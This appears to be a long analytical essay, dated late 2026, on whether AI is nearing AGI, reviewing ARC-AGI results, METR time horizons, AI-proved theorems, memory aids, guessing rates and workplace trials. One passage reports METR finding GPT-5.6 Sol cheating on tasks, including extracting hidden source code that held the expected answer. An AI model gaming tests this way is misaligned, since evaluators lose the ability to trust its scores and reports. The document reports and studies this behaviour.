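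After only imitating human games, AlphaStar was already better than 84% of ranked players. Most of its practice was the self-play that then took it past 99.8%. Imitation was also inefficient. AlphaStar studied 971,000 games, and a hobbyist who reached the same level after 1,000 would have needed only about a thousandth as many. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that the program had almost no chance of finding a good strategy without imitating people first, because it had up to 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and took thousands of steps before it learned whether it had won.

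Nobody has tested Bouchard's prediction that a professional would win a series of 100 games against AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues had AlphaStar play under anonymous accounts, which they note doesn't directly measure how well opponents could exploit it in repeated play. Grzegorz Komincz, one of the professionals who played the earlier version, said he could still spot some weaknesses in the later one.

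Including evolution in the human total, as a common reply suggests, helps less than it seems to. Evolution prepared the brain over hundreds of millions of years, but the human genome has about three billion letters with four possible values each, so it can hold at most about 750 megabytes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, holds more than 1,000 times as much. Evolution therefore can't have passed on much detailed knowledge. It more likely passed on a good way of learning, which sceptics think AI lacks.

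A better reply is that people bring earlier experience to a new task. A 20-year-old who tries a new game has already been awake for about 117,000 hours, and pretraining gives an LLM a similar background. Pretraining is very inefficient, since a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens and an LLM is trained on trillions. But a developer pays for pretraining once, and every copy of the model starts with what was learned.

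Once trained, LLMs can learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to their parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026) finds that this resembles how people infer a rule from a few cases. It also finds that, unlike people, LLMs tend to lose an earlier strategy when the data change and then need many new examples to recover it.

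Other comparisons still favour people. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) reviews recent research and concludes that LLMs are mostly less efficient than humans at learning and generalizing in reasoning tasks. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Learn by Watching Tutorial Videos?* (2026), an agent answered more questions correctly as it watched more videos, but it stayed below the human score, and people often needed only one good video. The human sample was small, so the result suggests that people learn better from the videos but doesn't reliably measure the gap.

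### Unfamiliar puzzles

In the first two versions of Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, as Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes them, each task shows two to six pairs of small coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might move every object as if gravity pulled it, or remove everything except the largest structure. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so memorized answers are useless.

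Ordinary people can do this. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public tried each task in version 2, and at least two of them solved it.

AI could not do it reliably in 2025. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports that GPT-5 scored 9.9% on version 2 of ARC-AGI, at $0.73 a task. The winner of that year's contest reached 24% at $0.20. Sceptics cited scores below 30% as decisive evidence that LLMs can't handle new problems, but higher scores followed within a few weeks. By December 2025 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had verified 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at $2.20 a task. A system that repeatedly refined the answers of Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 54%, at about $30 a task.

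In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4%. On 4 December ARC Prize announced that four contest teams had passed 85% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). The best team scored 91.25% with open-source AI and no internet access, as the winners' press release confirms (*Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*).

Version 3, which came out in March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scoring formula for each level:

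score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

If a person needs 10 actions and an AI needs 100, the AI scores 1%. So a system can score very low either because it can't solve the games or because it takes many more actions than a person to solve them.

The best model scored 0.37% at launch. Its successors that spring did little better, partly because they mistook new games for old ones. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how GPT-5.5 took one game for Breakout, when it was really about combinations of keys. Scores then rose very quickly:

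| Model | Standard set-up | With the developer's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 0.43% | No score given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | No score given |
| GPT-6 Astra (autumn) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (autumn) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (by December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (by December) | 81.2% | No score given |

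The most important result is that Astra, with its memory features on, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize set the human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public. It had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. AlphaStar needed many lifetimes of practice to master one game, while Astra can learn a small new one from less experience than a person needs.

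Astra still costs far more than human testers. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000 and covered only some of the 110 non-public games, so each game cost at least $170. Human testers received about $18 per completed game. At these prices, Astra would exceed the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times the human cost.

There are also reasons to doubt how far the result extends. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of version 3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the model's score on version 3 with its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, where Opus 5 improved much less. When one of those games combined its rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor.

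A system can also do well on one ARC format without being generally intelligent. Cognizant trained a tiny model, with 75 million parameters, only on ARC puzzles. It solved about 76% of the public version 1 tasks but scored only 17% on version 2.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Unlike most jobs, the games have fixed rules and clear goals, and a player can finish one in minutes. The foundation plans to release a fourth version of its benchmark in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

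### Long procedures

Another influential piece of sceptical evidence came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on puzzles of steadily increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

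Reasoning models beat ordinary LLMs on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both failed to solve any of the hardest ones. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models also began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left. Giving them the correct method in the prompt hardly helped. One model made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed within about five moves on a river-crossing puzzle with a much shorter solution, which suggests that it relied on having seen the Tower of Hanoi often in training.

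In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the Apple study had no solution, yet the Apple team had marked the models wrong for not solving them. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzles, the models also had to write out every move. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens at ten tokens a move, but the limit was 64,000. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, the models wrote one correctly.

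The token limit doesn't fully explain the failures, because the models already failed at around ten disks, which take only 1,023 moves. Small slips explain more of them. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has a 36% chance of completing 1,023 moves without a mistake, and practically no chance of completing 32,767. People would make slips too, and most would prefer to solve the puzzle with a computer.

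AI agents now do this routinely. In one of ARC Prize's tests, Astra could run code, and it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols. The Apple study is therefore good evidence that the LLMs of 2025 were unreliable at long procedures without tools, but little evidence of what an agent with a code interpreter can do.

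### New ideas in mathematics

By the summer of 2026, AI had already proved theorems that were enough to answer Bouchard's question about new ideas. Since September, it has also settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The solution shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reports in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, they did about a century of continuous work in total. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, with a lot of help from AI, proved that this can also happen without an outside force.

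OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving the notoriously difficult problems called NP-complete. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, followed in November. According to Faisal, Alpöge produced it with Claude. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The question was whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller subspace into itself, and Claude built a counterexample.

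Some of these results needed very little human help. Nakanune.ru's *ИИ решил еще две важные математические задачи* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon proved, almost by itself, the three-dimensional case of a 1957 conjecture by Hadwiger, which is that any solid without dents can be covered by eight smaller copies of itself. A second AI system then translated the proof into Lean, a language in which software can check every step.

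All this is hard to dismiss as recombining what others have written. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Todd had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that require new insight. But between the end of 2025 and September 2026, AI went from 40% to 94% on FrontierMath, a test made up of hard problems with known answers, and it began solving famous open problems at about the same time.

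It is harder to say whether this originality extends to subjects where ideas are expensive to check. Suppose one idea in 10,000 is good. If a program can test each idea for $1, finding the good one costs $10,000. If each test takes an expert a week and costs $5,000, finding it costs $50 million. The same system could therefore be great at mathematics but useless for business strategy.

The extra cost shrinks if the system's first ideas are usually good, and some evidence suggests they are in mathematics. OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and it solved or made progress on 372 (about 9%), far better than one in 10,000. But the model may have tried and rejected many ideas before it answered, and it could learn to reject bad ones because it got clear feedback on mathematics in training. In fields without such feedback, the evidence is much weaker, as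 the rejected papers in Kapoor and colleagues' experiment suggest.

People also chose all the famous problems. Alexei Khokhlov, a member of the Russian Academy of Sciences, shares Ord's doubt that AI can find good problems by itself, Nakanune.ru reports. Twenty-five Fields Medal winners wrote in September that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. 안, in *[오그랲] 수백 년 된 난제들이 무너진다…2026년은 특이점의 원년일까?*, reports that mathematicians now use AI to help them understand the proofs that AI has written.

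How much this matters depends on the definition of AGI. Very few people could pose a question as fruitful as Riemann's, so AI doesn't need to do that to match ordinary professionals. But ordinary researchers, managers and designers decide which problems deserve their time, so AI has to do this about as well as they do.

### Learning after release

Developers keep an LLM's parameters (weights) fixed after release for several reasons, even though this prevents continual learning. Updating them risks catastrophic forgetting. One set of weights also serves millions of people, so a change that suits one customer would affect everyone else and could leak that customer's secrets. A separate set for each customer would avoid this but cost much more to run. Companies also test a model before they release it, and those tests would mean less if the model kept changing afterwards.

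Agents use substitutes for learning as people do. The simplest is to keep everything in the context, the text that the model can see while it works, but the context can only hold so much. If an employee reads, hears and writes the equivalent of 50,000 tokens a day, six months of work comes to more than six million tokens. A standard transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Software can shorten the record by summarizing old text, but may drop something that matters later.

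 Software can shorten the record by summarizing old text, at the risk of dropping something that later turns out to matter.

Results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much such memory aids help. In the official test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the software threw away the model's reasoning after every action, and the model scored 7.8%. With the same weights, the model scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept its reasoning and summarized older material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won ARC Prize's 2026 paper award with a different aid, which gave a model a complete record of what it had seen and done and let it search that record with code.

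Agents can also improve through practice. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) compares two controllers for a simulated robot, a network trained on recorded demonstrations and an LLM agent that practises a task and learns from its own attempts. The agent solved tasks that the network could not, but it was expensive.

Changing the weights themselves is harder. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues had a model write its own training material from a passage and then train on that material. Its accuracy at answering questions without seeing the passage rose from 33.5% to 47%. But as it trained on more passages, it gradually got worse at questions about the earlier ones.

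AI companies mostly avoid this problem by retraining. They collect experience from many copies of a model and use it to train the next version, which may arrive a few months later. This works well for skills that many customers need, but less well for what a new employee learns about one office. The employer may not want to share that knowledge, and it could be out of date by the next release.

None of these results shows an agent getting steadily better at one job over many months. A good test would be to have an agent work at a job from January to June, then compare it with a fresh copy that had read the same files. If the experienced agent did much better, its notes and practice would be giving it most of the benefit that people get from continual learning.

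### Physical skill

AGI doesn't require physical skill, but testing it is a useful way to examine LeCun's claim that LLMs don't understand the world. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, according to *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). That is much less reliable than a person, but surprisingly good for a model that wasn't built to control robots.

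Specialized models do better on narrower work. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. At one part a minute, that would mean a failure about every 25 minutes. Household work is harder because it varies more. The trained network in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* scored 0.371 on 50 simulated tasks, where 1 would mean completing all of them. The same team's winning score in the 2025 contest was 0.260.

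### Guessing when ignorant

A person who doesn't know something can say so, but LLMs often make up an answer instead, which is one of Marcus's longest-standing complaints. Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guessed instead of declining to answer, among the questions it didn't answer correctly. In autumn 2026, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

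These differences greatly affect how often a model's answers are wrong. Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If the first guesses on 59% of the other 40, it gives about 24 wrong answers, which is 28% of all its answers. If the second guesses on 4% of them, it gives one or two wrong answers, and on average under 3% of its answers are wrong.

The low rates show that LLMs don't have to guess often. But a model could get a perfect rate by refusing every question, so the rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. The test also covers facts rather than plans, and it may be harder for a model to notice that a plan rests on a bad assumption than to notice that it doesn't know a fact.

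### Which obstacles remain

The obstacles fall into four groups. "Worked around" means that the weakness remains but systems can often do the job anyway.

| Status | Claimed obstacle | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overcome | Solving new puzzles with fixed rules | 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, and up to 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with memory features |
| Overcome | Having new and correct ideas in mathematics | Proofs of several famous conjectures |
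| Worked around | Learning from little data during training | Models still need vast amounts of text, but can then learn small new games in fewer actions than people |
| Worked around | Carrying out long, exact procedures | Agents write programs to do them |
| Worked around | Remembering earlier work | Notes, summaries, searchable records and retraining |
| Shrinking | Planning and reliability over long tasks | Agents complete much longer jobs than in 2025, but still make mistakes |
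| Shrinking | Guessing when ignorant | Rates from 4% to 59%, depending on the model |
| Shrinking | Physical skill and learning from video | Real gains, but performance remains below that of people |
| Without clear progress | Choosing good questions and judging ideas that nobody can check cheaply | Little evidence of success outside mathematics and code |
| Without clear progress | Getting better at one job over many months | No convincing demonstration |

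The two obstacles in the last group are also the hardest to measure. A test of either would take months or a lot of experts' time, whereas software can score a thousand ARC games overnight. Some progress on them may therefore have gone unmeasured. But developers train models on what they can measure, so these abilities may really be improving more slowly than the rest.

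## Whether test scores predict ability at real work

Judgement and long-term improvement are hard to test, so forecasters rely on tests that are easier to run, especially METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes at a stated success rate.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR hires skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and software scores every attempt.

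METR next fits a curve to the scores. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), uses a logistic curve, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% horizon, because p is one-half when t equals H. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve passes 80%.

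A horizon of 16 hours refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon (interval for the latest models) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
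| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes (upper end above 20 hours) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (5 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55 hours) |

METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, so figures from before and after are not perfectly comparable. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the older set.

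The intervals are wide because METR had too few hard tasks. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. The journalist Timothy Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so little was left to set an upper limit. Even the enlarged set in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had only 31 long tasks, and METR had measured human times for five of them.

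Because there are so few hard tasks, small choices in the analysis can change the results a lot. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that fixing one mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR now labels any figure above 16 hours unreliable. The result for Mythos Preview therefore shows that the model's ability exceeded what the test can reliably measure, but not by how much.

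Cheating also makes test scores harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that in an earlier review of tasks longer than eight hours, METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate.

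### What a 50% success rate leaves out

Most employers want work that is right far more than half the time. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability at all.

Suppose an agent has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If H is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is (1/2)^(t/H). Its horizon at success rate p, meaning the task length at which it succeeds with probability p, is then H × ln(1/p) / ln 2.

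| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 4 h 49 min | If the 50% horizon is 16 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 93 minutes | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 4 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 25 seconds | 83 seconds |

On this assumption, a model that completes 16-hour tasks half the time succeeds 99.9% of the time only on tasks that take a person less than 90 seconds. Some ordinary jobs require that reliability. For example, a clerk who processes 1,000 forms a week and gets one wrong is 99.9% reliable.

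But the measurements do not fit the assumption of a constant failure rate. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, far below the 93 minutes in the table. The model fails more short tasks than this assumption predicts, and it should also complete more long ones. A curve through its two measured points gives it a 22% chance of completing a 40-hour task, compared with 0.3% under a constant failure rate.

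The most likely reason is that tasks differ in kind as well as in length. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its time horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every failure were due to chance, five attempts at a task with a 50% success rate would include at least one success 97% of the time. But in METR's results, GPT-5 could not complete much more than two-thirds of the tasks, even with repeated attempts.

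The constant-failure model also ignores the mistakes that agents find and repair themselves.

The figure of 83 seconds is therefore an illustration, not an estimate. METR's type of curve is no more reliable this far from the data, since it would put Opus 4.5's 99.9% horizon at about an eighth of a second. METR does not publish even a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. To be 95% sure that a model is at least 99.9% reliable, a tester would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no failures.

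An AI doesn't have to be perfect to be as reliable as a person. METR calculates task lengths only from successful human attempts, so a person given the same task would not always complete it. An AI's success rate should be compared with the human success rate, which varies a lot from job to job.

On METR's tests, once models can complete tasks of a given length 50% of the time, later models seem to reach 80%. In spring 2026, the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, an eightfold difference. METR finds that the two have followed very similar trends. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that horizons were growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, the 80% horizon would reach 12 hours about 11 months after the 50% horizon did.

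### Trials of people working with AI

METR ran its first trial on real work, which Bouchard used as evidence, in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

Those models are now far out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes a follow-up in which newer models did speed developers up, but METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable. Some developers declined to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work, so the raw data probably understate the true gain. Many developers also ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long each task took.

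METR has since run a pilot study that randomly assigned participants to different AI models. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. People with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was only a pilot, and the task had an obvious measure of success. The study also compared two AI models, so it does not show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

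The best-known study outside programming, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed more than 5,000 customer support workers as their employer introduced an AI assistant. With the assistant, they resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average. Novices gained the most, while the most experienced workers gained little speed and the quality of their work slipped slightly. One explanation is that the assistant passed on the habits of good workers to new ones. The assistant used technology from before GPT-4, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about present models.

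All these trials measure how much AI helps a person, but AGI would have to do the job alone. A tool can make people twice as productive and still be unable to do that.

### Agents working alone

The most detailed evidence on unaided work comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks by themselves:

| Length of task for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
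|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a METR-style curve to these figures, with the two groups placed at three and six hours, gives a rough time horizon for real work. The 50% horizon rose from about 54 minutes in March to about 2 hours 20 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17 minutes.

If both rates continued, agents would complete a month's work with 50% reliability by about spring 2029, but with 80% reliability only by around 2040. Four data points are too few to support a forecast, and the 80% figures rest on tasks shorter than any in the table. Still, the gap between the two dates shows how much the answer for 2032 could depend on how reliable agents must be to do a job.

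The technology writer Ramez Naam reaches similar figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after a correction for unclear or impossible tasks, and about nine minutes at Google. Projections from METR's tests give task lengths, at the same success rate, that are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

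Part of this gap exists because METR times contractors who are new to each project. Naam notes that an expert who knows the work might be as much as ten times faster, so a job that takes such an expert 16 minutes could count as 160 minutes on METR's scale. Dividing the gap by ten leaves a factor of about three to four, which is still large but no longer suggests that the tests measure something unrelated to work.

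Naam also argues that the gap is widening. The fitted figures support this at 80% success, but at 50%, performance on real tasks has improved almost as quickly as on test tasks, for which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. OpenAI's staff may have given agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI warns about such changes.

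Agents do worse when people judge the finished work. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's automatic tests. They objected to the code's quality and to breaches of project conventions, which the tests don't check.

Complete projects are even harder for agents. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, which gave agents 240 freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of them. Agents have improved a lot since then, so this result is mainly useful as a baseline.

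A much newer study, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models on office tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its own index of AI capabilities. This is strong evidence that top test scores do not yet mean a model can replace an employee. However, the evidence comes from one small research organization, and a model that falls short of its standard can still save its staff a lot of time.

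### Revenue and the wider economy

Customers find AI useful. OpenAI and Anthropic together now have annualized revenue of about $130 billion, and businesses would not keep paying so much for tools that only did well on tests.

That is still only about 0.65% of the $20 trillion a year that Erdil estimated the world pays for remote work, which AI might one day do. If AI could already do all of this work cheaply, and employers had adopted it, spending on AI should be far higher.

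GDP and total employment show no large effect from AI so far. But at current revenue, even a real benefit would be hard to see. If customers gained three times what they paid the two companies, the benefit would be $390 billion, about 0.3% of world output. Ordinary booms and recessions move output by more than that. Employment is an even less direct measure, because a company whose workers become more productive may cut its prices, sell more and keep all its staff.

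GDP growth, by contrast, could overstate how capable AI is, because building data centres adds to output whether or not the AI inside them is any good.

The economic figures therefore show that AI has not yet replaced a large share of office workers, but they are much weaker evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2032.

### Why high scores have had modest effects

One explanation, which Bouchard also gives, is that tests favour well-specified tasks. METR rated many of its own tasks for "messiness" on a scale from 0 to 16. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* reports that the average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* adds that the tasks involve no other people or agents, and that few penalise mistakes or require careful use of a limited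 resource.

This explanation has good support. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, found that agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify. In one test, agents recreated complex programs without seeing the original code. They were much weaker at work that needed strategic judgement. METR has also found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that this finding also rests on scores from well-specified tests.

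In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's tests with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The best recent models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were nevertheless "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models' judgement is therefore improving, but from a low level, and there are too few measurements to establish a trend.

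Slow adoption is another possible explanation. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!) argues that a new record for autonomy will not by itself persuade companies to hand over control. Kapoor and colleagues argue that institutions can also delay change for years after a technology works.

Slow adoption doesn't fully explain the gap, which persists even where people use AI heavily. By October the median researcher at OpenAI was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, yet agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. In METR's 2025 trial, too, the developers used the tools but worked more slowly. Slow adoption can help explain why GDP has barely moved, but it can't explain why agents fail at tasks that enthusiastic users give them.

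Some of what looks like slow adoption may also be a sensible response to unreliable work. Suppose a job takes a person four hours, an agent gets it right half the time, and checking the result takes an hour. If the person redoes every failure from scratch, the job takes three hours on average, a saving of a quarter. If checking takes two and a half hours, the average is four and a half hours, and the company does better without the agent. If the agent then succeeds 90% of the time, the average falls to 2.9 hours. A modest improvement in reliability could therefore cause a sudden rise in adoption. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that checking is a burden at OpenAI, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

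Checking costs less when a task has a clear score, but agents can still be worse value than people. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model, the same task as in the public contest. According to The Decoder, none was better value than people on budgets above $3,300, and some weren't at any budget. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 buys 22 hours of human work. Newer models may well do better.

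The remaining explanation is that AI's abilities are narrower than its scores suggest. On this view, agents would still fail at many kinds of work even if somebody specified the tasks clearly and companies adopted AI at once. OpenAI's results for different kinds of research work are the best evidence for it:

| Kind of work | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
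| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

Code for running models ranks at the bottom, even though engineers can easily check it by running it and measuring its speed, so ease of checking can't be all that matters. Agents seem to struggle with something else about this work, perhaps the number of connected systems they have to understand at once. The comparison is imperfect because monitoring jobs may be shorter or easier. But METR also finds that time horizons differ between fields, and expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

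All three explanations are therefore partly right. Slow adoption mainly delays AGI's effects. Because tests favour well-specified tasks, forecasts based on their scores put AGI too early, by months if judgement improves as fast as coding and by many years if it doesn't. Narrow ability matters most, because AGI has to match people at nearly all intellectual work. Its arrival date depends on the kinds of work at which agents improve most slowly, which researchers have only just begun to track.

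## Whether AI can speed up AI research enough to clear the obstacles

An AI that is poor at many kinds of work could still bring AGI closer if it were good at AI research. Faster research might remove its weaknesses much sooner than past progress suggests.

### The feedback loop and its brakes

80,000 Hours describes a feedback loop in which AI helps improve the next model, which then arrives sooner and does a larger share of the work on its successor.

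Even if AI does all of a company's research, progress can slow down if ideas become harder to find. Suppose doubling the efficiency of the company's methods lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, twice the workforce finishes it in three-quarters of the time, so the doublings might take 12 months, then 9, then less than 7. If each doubling takes three times as much research as the one before, they would take 12 months, then 18, then 27.

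Experiments also need computing power, so doubling the number of researchers without adding chips might make research only 1.4 times as fast. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before, it would then take about 6% longer, so progress would not accelerate.

Waiting for experiments would limit the speed of AI research long before AI could do all of the work. Suppose a researcher spends two days writing code, two days waiting for a result and one day deciding what to try next. An AI that writes code instantly would cut this cycle from five days to three, making research about 1.7 times as fast, and better coding couldn't speed it up any further. This is an example of Amdahl's law, the rule that the steps that aren't sped up limit how fast the whole process can get. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* describes the early dates in the AI 2027 scenario as a bet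 that such steps won't matter much. To reach the scenario's tenfold speedup, AI would have to remove 90% of the time that research takes, including most of the waiting.

Better judgement about which experiments to run, known as research taste, can help make up for the shortage of chips. If one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, and better judgement raises that to one in five, the same chips produce twice as many improvements. Mowshowitz thinks AI companies still need human researchers because people have better ideas and better taste than AI.

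### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed evidence on how much AI is speeding up AI research. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and conducted about 15 interviews. The material Anthropic showed them included test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient its training methods had become, and figures for staff, computing power and spending on AI agents, according to a list Mowshowitz reproduces. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

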